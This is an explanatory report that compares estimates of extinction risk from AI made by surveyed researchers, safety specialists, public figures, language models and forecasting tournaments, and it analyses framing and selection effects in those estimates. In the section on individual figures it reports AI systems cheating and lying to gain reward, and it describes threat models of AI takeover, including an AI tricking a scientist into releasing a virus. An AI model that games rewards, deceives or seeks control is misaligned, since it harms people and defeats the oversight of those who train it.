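AI Impacts published the results of the latest round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It appeared in September 2026, according to two press reports, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The respondents had answered in December 2024, before the agent incidents of 2026.

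Portfolio says the number of replies fell from 2,052 to 1,580 because replies from people AI Impacts had invited by mistake were removed. It also says the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the venues used to build the mailing list. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise or lower the figures.

### Four versions of one question

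Since 2023, AI Impacts has used four versions of its question about the worst outcomes. Three of them concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and differ only in the cause or the deadline. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics of the survey, gives the wording.

| Version | Cause of the outcome | Deadline | Median in 2023 |
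|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 5% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% |
| Century | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% |
| Long-run effect | Human-level AI, with an effect that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | 5% |

Every respondent gets the long-run version and one of the other three, chosen at random. Because of this random assignment, differences in answers between versions should come from the wording or from chance, not from the kind of researcher who answered.

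Loss of control is the narrower cause, so its higher median seems to be such an effect of wording. The century version is harder to interpret. Its median equals the one for a disaster at any time, which could be consistent if researchers expect the danger to come soon or not at all. It may also mean that respondents paid little attention to the deadline. The medians alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The century version is still the best one to compare with forecasts for 2100, because it has a similar horizon.

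In the long-run version, respondents assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Extinction is only an example ("e.g.") of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents can also count outcomes far short of it. This broader definition and the assumption that human-level AI will exist should both raise the answer, while dividing 100% among five outcomes might lower it. The match with the general version's 5% could therefore be a coincidence.

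AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar, and that this holds across the different wordings. This is true of the four wordings it tried, but all four called for a percentage, and none was about extinction alone.

Grace acknowledges the second limitation. She writes that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low because some respondents described other disasters in their written comments. A headline that calls the survey's 5% or 10% a "risk of extinction" therefore probably overstates how likely the researchers think extinction is.

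### From 5% to 10%

Answers to the general version of the question varied widely in 2023. The median was 5% and the mean about 16%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Depending on the version, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Many of these respondents, optimists and pessimists alike, saw a real chance of the opposite outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68.3% of them thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents (0.683 × 0.48) therefore held both views. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

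In the December 2024 round, the median answer to the general version of the question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across the general, loss-of-control and century versions, 1,489 people answered, and their mean answer was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People who answer such questions favor round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. A median can therefore stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people change their minds. If 49 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the other 51 answer 10% or more, the median is 10%. If two of those who said 10% had said 5% instead, the median would be 5%, while the mean would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

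The real figures are almost exactly at this tipping point, because 51% of the answers in 2024 were 10% or higher. The mean is a better measure of how much opinion moved, but even its rise is uncertain. If the standard deviation of the answers is about 23 percentage points, and about 750 people answered the general version in 2024, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one point between the two years. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so the mix of people who replied may have changed.

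### All tasks in 2042, all occupations in 2098

AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do everything that people do. It asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern what is feasible, not what companies will choose to do.

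| Round | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In every round, the researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation decades later than they would be able to do every task. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

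*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible reasons. Respondents to the question about tasks assume that science continues without major disruption, while respondents to the question about occupations receive no such instruction. Some people may think of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may overlook the instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption. And before giving a date for all occupations, respondents first consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Thinking about hard cases may push the date back. (The job they named most often was in computing or mathematics, which is to say something close to their own.)

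A cleaner test keeps the event the same and changes only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of machines doing all tasks. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Different assumptions about science or physical work can't explain this gap, because both groups were asked about the same event under the same assumptions.

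Most of the researchers therefore seem to work out a forecast when asked, rather than report one they had already settled on, and the form of the question influences the result. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

This affects the extinction figures in two ways. First, the danger within a century depends partly on how much of the century includes very capable AI. Counting from December 2024, a researcher who expects machines to do everything by 2042 is considering 82 years with such machines, compared with only 26 for one who expects them in 2098. The same researcher might give either date, depending on the question.

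The survey answers are also imprecise. If changing the form of the answer can double the estimated time until a familiar milestone, it could plausibly double or halve the estimated probability of an outcome that most respondents have thought about much less. The difference between 5% and 10% is therefore not very informative, though it would take a much larger effect to reduce these answers to one in a million.

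### The researchers who did not reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not take part, and about 90% did not in 2024. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many AI researchers never opened the survey because they are not very concerned about the risks. If so, respondents would be more worried than AI researchers as a whole.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the general version. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The study gives such self-selection among the audience as one likely reason for the gap. It also lists the difference between the two populations, changes to the question and the answer format, and more than two years of AI progress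 between the surveys. It does not separate the effects of these factors.

One can calculate how much self-selection would change AI Impacts' results. Suppose researchers who give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They made up 51% of respondents in 2024, so their share of everyone invited would be 0.51/(0.51 + 2 × 0.49), or about 34%. If they were three times as likely to reply, their share would be about 26%. In both cases the median would fall below 10%, but at least a quarter of those invited would still give a probability of at least 10%.

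AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is smaller than this. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who opened the survey could see three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

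Grace also works out a worst case for people who quit or skipped questions. If the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped an extinction question, the true median would be the answer that now stands at the 45th percentile. In 2023 that answer was also 5%. (The clustering of answers on round numbers helps here, because the same answer covers a wide band of percentiles.)

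None of this accounts for people who chose not to start the survey. One was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and argued that such wording promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

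Grace knows of a few similar cases. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link to explain why. Only twelve people gave a reason, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thinks it possible but unlikely that about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. She argues that even then the effect on the results would be small.

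Her conclusion holds for the 2023 median but not for the 2024 one. Since 90% of invitees did not reply, 10% of the non-respondents would be 9% of everyone invited. If all of that 9% would have given low answers, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the true median is the answer at about the 45th percentile of the replies. In 2024, 49% of the answers were below 10%, so the true median would be below 10%. A boycott by 10% of the non-respondents could therefore make the median appear to have risen when it had not.

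Other differences in who replies have smaller effects, and some bias the estimate in the opposite direction. In 2023, women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

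AI Impacts pays respondents $50, and Grace suggests paying a group of them much more. If AI Impacts chose that group at random and more of its members replied, the group would include people who ignore the ordinary invitation. Lower probabilities from that group would show that the ordinary sample is more worried than AI researchers in general, and would give some idea of how much.

### Little thought and round numbers

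AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, to find out whether the results depended on people with a strong interest in AI risk. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", the answer for people with a particular interest in the subject. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment among those who said "a little" or "very little" was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

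This is good evidence that the 5% figure did not come from people strongly worried about AI. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to promote it. But the same evidence supports the objection that many respondents had barely considered the question, and the survey's many other questions would have left them little time to do so.

AI Impacts replies that researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so the 5% is not simply the result of careless answers. But the comparison cannot show how answers would change if everyone thought harder, because people who are already worried are more likely to spend time thinking about the risk.

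Some critics suspect that respondents write 5% when they mean a very small number. Many people rarely use fractions of a percent, and they may choose a whole number between 0 and 100 when asked for a probability. Grace answers that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would then write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of those answers stood for tiny numbers too. She accepts that some answers of 0% and 1% may stand for probabilities far below 1%, but this would leave the median unchanged and barely affect the mean.

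Her argument deals well with rounding, but there is more serious evidence that comparing extinction with other risks may change people's estimates. In the survey of the general public, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when respondents answered in odds after reading about other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. After seeing the odds for lightning, a person might decide that 5% was far too high, even if she had not been rounding when she wrote it.

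Grace knows of only one observation of this effect, and she points out that the lower answers are not necessarily better. A list of rare accidents may lower people's answers, just as a list of frightening scenarios raises them. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random group of AI researchers the same examples and asking them for odds. Until someone does, it is unknown how much another format would change the survey's answers.

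### Experts in building AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that AI researchers may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence how AI develops. Writing machine learning papers does not require forecasting wars, epidemics or government policy, so a researcher who knows exactly how a model learns may have no special insight into whether a government would shut down a dangerous one. The 2022 forecasting tournament was partly an attempt to compare subject experts with people who have a record of accurate forecasts.

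Career choice may also affect the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism could lead them to give earlier dates for human-level AI. Its effect on their estimates of disaster is less clear. People who expect AI to become very powerful could see more danger in it, or they could have joined the field because they saw little danger in it.

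Researchers' forecasts of AI progress have moved earlier in each new survey round so far. The year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the round after that. If a group's forecasts took account of everything it knew, slow progress should surprise it about as often as fast progress. Three revisions toward earlier dates are weak evidence of a bias, since three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time. But the thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 suggests that many respondents had not foreseen how quickly AI would advance, even though it was their own field.

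Grace defends the survey on two grounds without claiming that its probabilities are reliable. First, it shows that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk. People have often assumed that none do, which would be reassuring if it were true. Second, she argues that governments already rely on implicit guesses about a technology's harms when they decide to hurry or regulate it, and that the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own.

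The argument from reassurance is stronger than the argument about policy because it depends only on many researchers taking the danger seriously, which would still be true if the median were half the reported figure. The argument about policy depends on the numbers being roughly right, since an insurer or regulator deciding how much to spend on prevention would act very differently on 0.1% than on 10%. The survey alone is not enough to establish which figure is closer to the truth.

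### Surveys that ask about concern

Other surveys of AI researchers seem to give different estimates from those of AI Impacts. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an earlier AI Impacts summary, mentions a survey by Zhang and colleagues that asked a similar question about extremely bad outcomes. The median answer was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. A gap of that size is not surprising when respondents answer in round numbers and the questions are worded slightly differently.

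The conflict is larger with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by the Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results suggest researchers are not concerned. AI Impacts points to weaknesses in the survey, including a response rate of 4% and the apparent exclusion of 20% of the completed questionnaires. The objection about exclusion is weak coming from AI Impacts, which left out 23% of the replies in its own 2024 round, though it had a clear reason.

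The two results could both be correct. A researcher can give extinction or disempowerment a 5% probability and still be more concerned about false information or inequality, because she thinks these are almost certain to get worse. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 thought that six scenarios, including the spread of false information and authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Asking people what worries them most is a poor way to find out how probable they think the worst case is.

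The same problem affects a survey that the press reported in the autumn of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably the survey of 103 AI researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible.

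These figures are shares of respondents who chose a phrase, not probabilities. One researcher may call a 2% risk "somewhat plausible", and another may use the phrase for a 40% risk. A "major risk" is also not the same as a disaster. Playtech reports that 9.7% of the respondents expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. That share measures something different from AI Impacts' median of 10%, because a researcher who gave a 10% chance to extinction and a 60% chance to a good outcome would probably have told Cybernews that she expected a good one. With only 103 respondents, a share near 50% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, not counting any bias from who chose to reply.

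## Estimates from safety specialists, public figures and language models

Many AI researchers had hardly thought about human extinction before AI Impacts asked them how likely it was. People who work on preventing such a disaster have thought about it much more and usually give higher estimates.

### Safety specialists

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were at least 70%.

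The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an epidemic could also count. Most attendees were probably thinking mainly of AI, but their median for AI alone could not coherently exceed 25% and may have been lower. They also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future, even if humans as they exist today had disappeared.

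The median attendee gave a 50% chance that AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy would exist by 2033. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so dates account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

The results of an earlier survey depended heavily on who replied. In 2021 a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, wrote to people who studied long-term AI topics at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. He set no deadline, and even a peaceful future could qualify if it fell far enough short of its potential. The 44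 respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of 40%. The median was 70% among those who said they worked at MIRI and 26% among those who said they worked at OpenAI.

At about the same time, another team surveyed 75 specialists from an overlapping set of organizations about existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, although this question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the first survey. The second team also had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Such a list can make low answers seem normal. The form of a question may therefore affect specialists' answers too, despite the time they have spent on the subject.

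### A Swedish poll with refusals

In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave the highest estimates, 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Another group declined to give a figure because too little is known.

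The professors' answers are even more extreme than they look because they cover a shorter period. A 60% risk by 2050 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 3.9% a year, ten times the rate implied by the Summit's 25% by 2100.

Refusals make a poll like this hard to summarize. If ten of the fifty had declined, the median of the whole group could lie anywhere between the 15th and the 26th lowest of the forty remaining answers. Even that range assumes that the ten have estimates they haven't shared, but they say they have none.

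### Individual figures in the debate of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger then published his estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several estimates already in circulation, including those of Amodei, Musk and Yampolskiy.

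| Person | Figure | Endpoint | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Extinction | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board member | About 50%, if people build AI as fast as they can | AI takeover | None stated |
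| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10% to 25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | None stated |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and Tesla | About 20% | P(doom) | None stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | P(doom) | None stated |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0% | Doom | None stated |

Most of these numbers came with little reasoning. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports Hubinger's figure without any calculation. In August Hinton put the danger at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Vesti.bg's *ИИ може да унищожи човечеството* reports that this remark referred to the next decade, the same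 period as Hubinger's estimate.

Irving and Nanda spoke in a video interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high". Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and safety team members were overrepresented among those who agreed to talk.

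Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives a much fuller argument in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He expects AI to speed up AI research, which could soon produce billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything. Developers train AI systems by rewarding high scores, and the systems increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches a system to cheat more cleverly, and Christiano thinks no available remedy is reliable yet. He concludes that the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies.

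His evidence about cheating is a reason to take loss of control seriously, but it does not show whether the probability is 50% or 20%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes another estimate from him, a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. That is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not of whether it will take over.

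Takeover is also a different outcome from extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover, so Shlegeris's 35% and Hubinger's "above 10%" imply similar views about extinction.

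Among the sceptics, Huang promised a zero percent chance of doom, according to *AI kommer inte döda oss*, a column in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS. He probably meant that the danger is too small to bother with, since no evidence could ever raise a probability of exactly zero. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, calls any figure a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner reports. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, gives no number. In Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, he calls the risk low but impossible to rule out, and he expects AI progress to slow down.

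According to the Los Angeles Times, optimists argue that even a very strong AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make dangerous attempts easy to stop. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, he says that scientists already ask AI assistants which experiments to run, so a much more capable system could trick a scientist into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus is not like pouring out a box of Lego and watching it assemble itself. Larsen and Xing disagree partly about how much practical laboratory skill an AI could supply or get from people, which is easier to investigate than the probability of doom. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI,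 argues that claims about extinction need to be falsifiable.

People on both sides have something to gain. Some cynics say that AI companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors. Nvidia has a financial reason to play down the danger, because it earns its money from the chips that AI companies buy. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. These motives are a reason to check people's arguments, but they don't show whether to adjust an estimate up or down.

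### Language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. On November 6, 2026, he sent each model the original wording and asked for a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He repeated every request five times and averaged the answers.

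The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023. The cause rated most likely was loss of control in 88% of answers, organizational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

Kauk warns that these are not independent judgments and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. About 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models did not simply copy the researchers' median answer to the same question, which was 5%. AI Impacts' newer median of 10% matches the models' figure, but it appeared in September 2026, after at least half of the models had come out. The models could have picked up 10% from many other places, such as the 2023 median for loss of control or the public statements of people like Hinton.

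More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. The other results give little support to the idea that better reasoning caused this rise, even though expensive models tend to be more capable. At the same price, newer models are usually more capable than older ones, yet their estimates were no higher. Longer reasoning also barely changed the estimates, though at the highest setting it raised the top of the 90% interval by 2.7 percentage points. Differences in training could raise the estimates of expensive models without making them any better at judging the danger.

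### Worried before they joined, or convinced by study

Safety specialists may give high estimates because people who already feared AI went into safety work, or because studying the subject convinced them that AI is dangerous. Either explanation would fit the same survey result.

Suppose half of all AI researchers would put the risk at 5% and half at 35%, however much they studied it, and the worried half are nine times as likely to take up safety work. Then 90% of safety specialists would be from the worried half, and the specialists' mean estimate would be 32%, compared with 20% for all researchers. Anyone who knew how likely each half was to enter the field could correct for this by weighting the two halves equally. Now suppose instead that everyone starts at 5% and that sound evidence raises the average to 32% among those who study it. Then the specialists' mean needs no correction, and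 the outsiders' 5% is too low.

Specialists' estimates may also reflect both persuasion and selection. If a hundred people study the arguments and only the thirty who are convinced stay in the field, a survey of the field will make the arguments look far more persuasive than they were.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders have not considered and rejected the specialists' case. The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts in which only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being shut down. But 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of the concern did not depend on knowing that argument. The gap between the MIRI and OpenAI estimates in 2021 also suggests that studying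 the subject does not lead everyone to the same figure. Separating the two explanations would require surveying the same people before and after they studied the subject, including those who lost interest.

### Repeated numbers

One critic of the Summit survey objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their views, and had pointed them to memos by prominent members of the field before polling them. An organizer accepted that the guests shared many views, but thought it likely that many had answered before reading the memos. The objection to the memos concerns anchoring, people's tendency to shift their answers toward a number or opinion they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the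 wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

Published estimates of the probability of doom are more relevant than a number from a wheel of fortune, and adjusting toward them can be sensible. Hubinger, for example, knows things about Anthropic's models that outsiders do not. But if someone moves toward his figure for that reason, their estimate partly relies on his evidence, and treating the two estimates as independent counts that evidence twice.

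Social pressure can have a similar effect. One researcher who discussed the 2021 survey had noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities for advanced AI when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. A figure like 10% may appeal partly because it sounds serious without sounding extreme.

When estimates share influences, their average can be much less accurate than their number suggests. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. If ρ is 0.5, the 59 answers from the Summit carry about as much information as two independent ones, and so do the answers of 241 language models. Even if ρ is 0.1, the models' answers are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Treating the models as independent would give their mean a misleadingly small standard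 error of 0.3 percentage points.

The real correlations are unknown, but some estimates clearly overlap. Hinton, speaking to the BBC, endorsed a figure that Hubinger had just made famous, so his remark adds little to Hubinger's estimate. The 10% to 20% that Hinton gave on CNN a month earlier is a better record of his own opinion, though he described that opinion as a gut feeling.

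## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the gap between experts and superforecasters

People who give a probability of doom in a survey or an interview rarely have to explain it, and they face no penalty for being wrong. To change this, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid participants for accuracy, asked them to write down their reasons, and had subject experts and superforecasters argue with each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead both groups to the same good estimates. After four months the two groups were still far apart, most of all on AI.

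### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. (Hadshar reverses the two numbers, which cannot be right because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI.) Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI. The others were experts on epidemics, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general.

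*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, describes how participants worked through 59 questions. Each person first forecast alone. The institute then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams. After these teams debated the questions, it merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate, and everyone forecast again. Finally, participants could read another team's arguments and revise their answers once more. Throughout, everyone gave their own probability for each question, so teams never had to agree on one.

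The institute offered bonuses for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. But it could not pay accuracy bonuses in 2022 for forecasts about 2100, because nobody yet knew which were correct. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

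For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted these answers best got the highest score. The idea is that if the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers is to work out what the evidence supports. In a randomized experiment, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored with ordinary Brier scores, though the experiment could only compare them on questions with known answers.

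Reciprocal scoring rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, so it couldn't detect an error that everyone shared. If all superforecasters said 0.4% and the right figure was 5%, a participant who predicted that they would say 0.4% would still get the best score. The method gave participants a reason to think hard about the question, but it didn't directly reward them for getting their own probability right.

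### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median answers at the end of the tournament.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remain) | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
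| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remain) | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' median. The ratio was larger for earlier dates, at 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. The superforecasters put more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk between 2050 and 2100, while the experts put a little under two-thirds in that period.

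The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Their median for extinction from all causes was 1%, although their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters add up to only about 0.47%. Medians don't have to add up, and some participants may have had other causes in mind. But the gap of about half a percentage point is larger than the estimate for AI, which is a reason not to take the second digit of 0.38% seriously.

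The groups agreed much more about how to divide resources for prevention. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent the various disasters. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The only exception was in the survey after the tournament. Asked to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on prevention, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

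### The spread within each group

Disagreement within each group was far larger than the gap between the medians. Excluding answers of zero, the superforecasters' highest estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For 2030, their highest estimate was about ten billion times their lowest.

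The experts' median is imprecise because only 29 people answered and their answers varied widely. Suppose the 29 answers were evenly spaced between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by the same factor. The median would be about 3%, as in the tournament. Its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly the tenth-lowest answer (about 1%) to the twentieth-lowest (about 10%). Another sample of AI experts, chosen in the same way, could easily have produced a median of 1.5% or 6%.

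Some of the spread may not reflect real differences of opinion. As Morris explains in an account written with the institute, people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Researchers don't yet know whether forecasters can reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. This matters most for the 2030 figures, where the superforecasters' median for extinction was one in a million. It matters less for the experts' 3% by 2100, a probability in the range people use for ordinary events.

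The experts also weren't a random sample of people who know about AI. The institute recruited them partly through organizations that work on existential risk, and through blogs and Twitter. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI an urgent danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. As with other groups of specialists, some may have been worried before they became experts. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

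### Why months of debate changed so little

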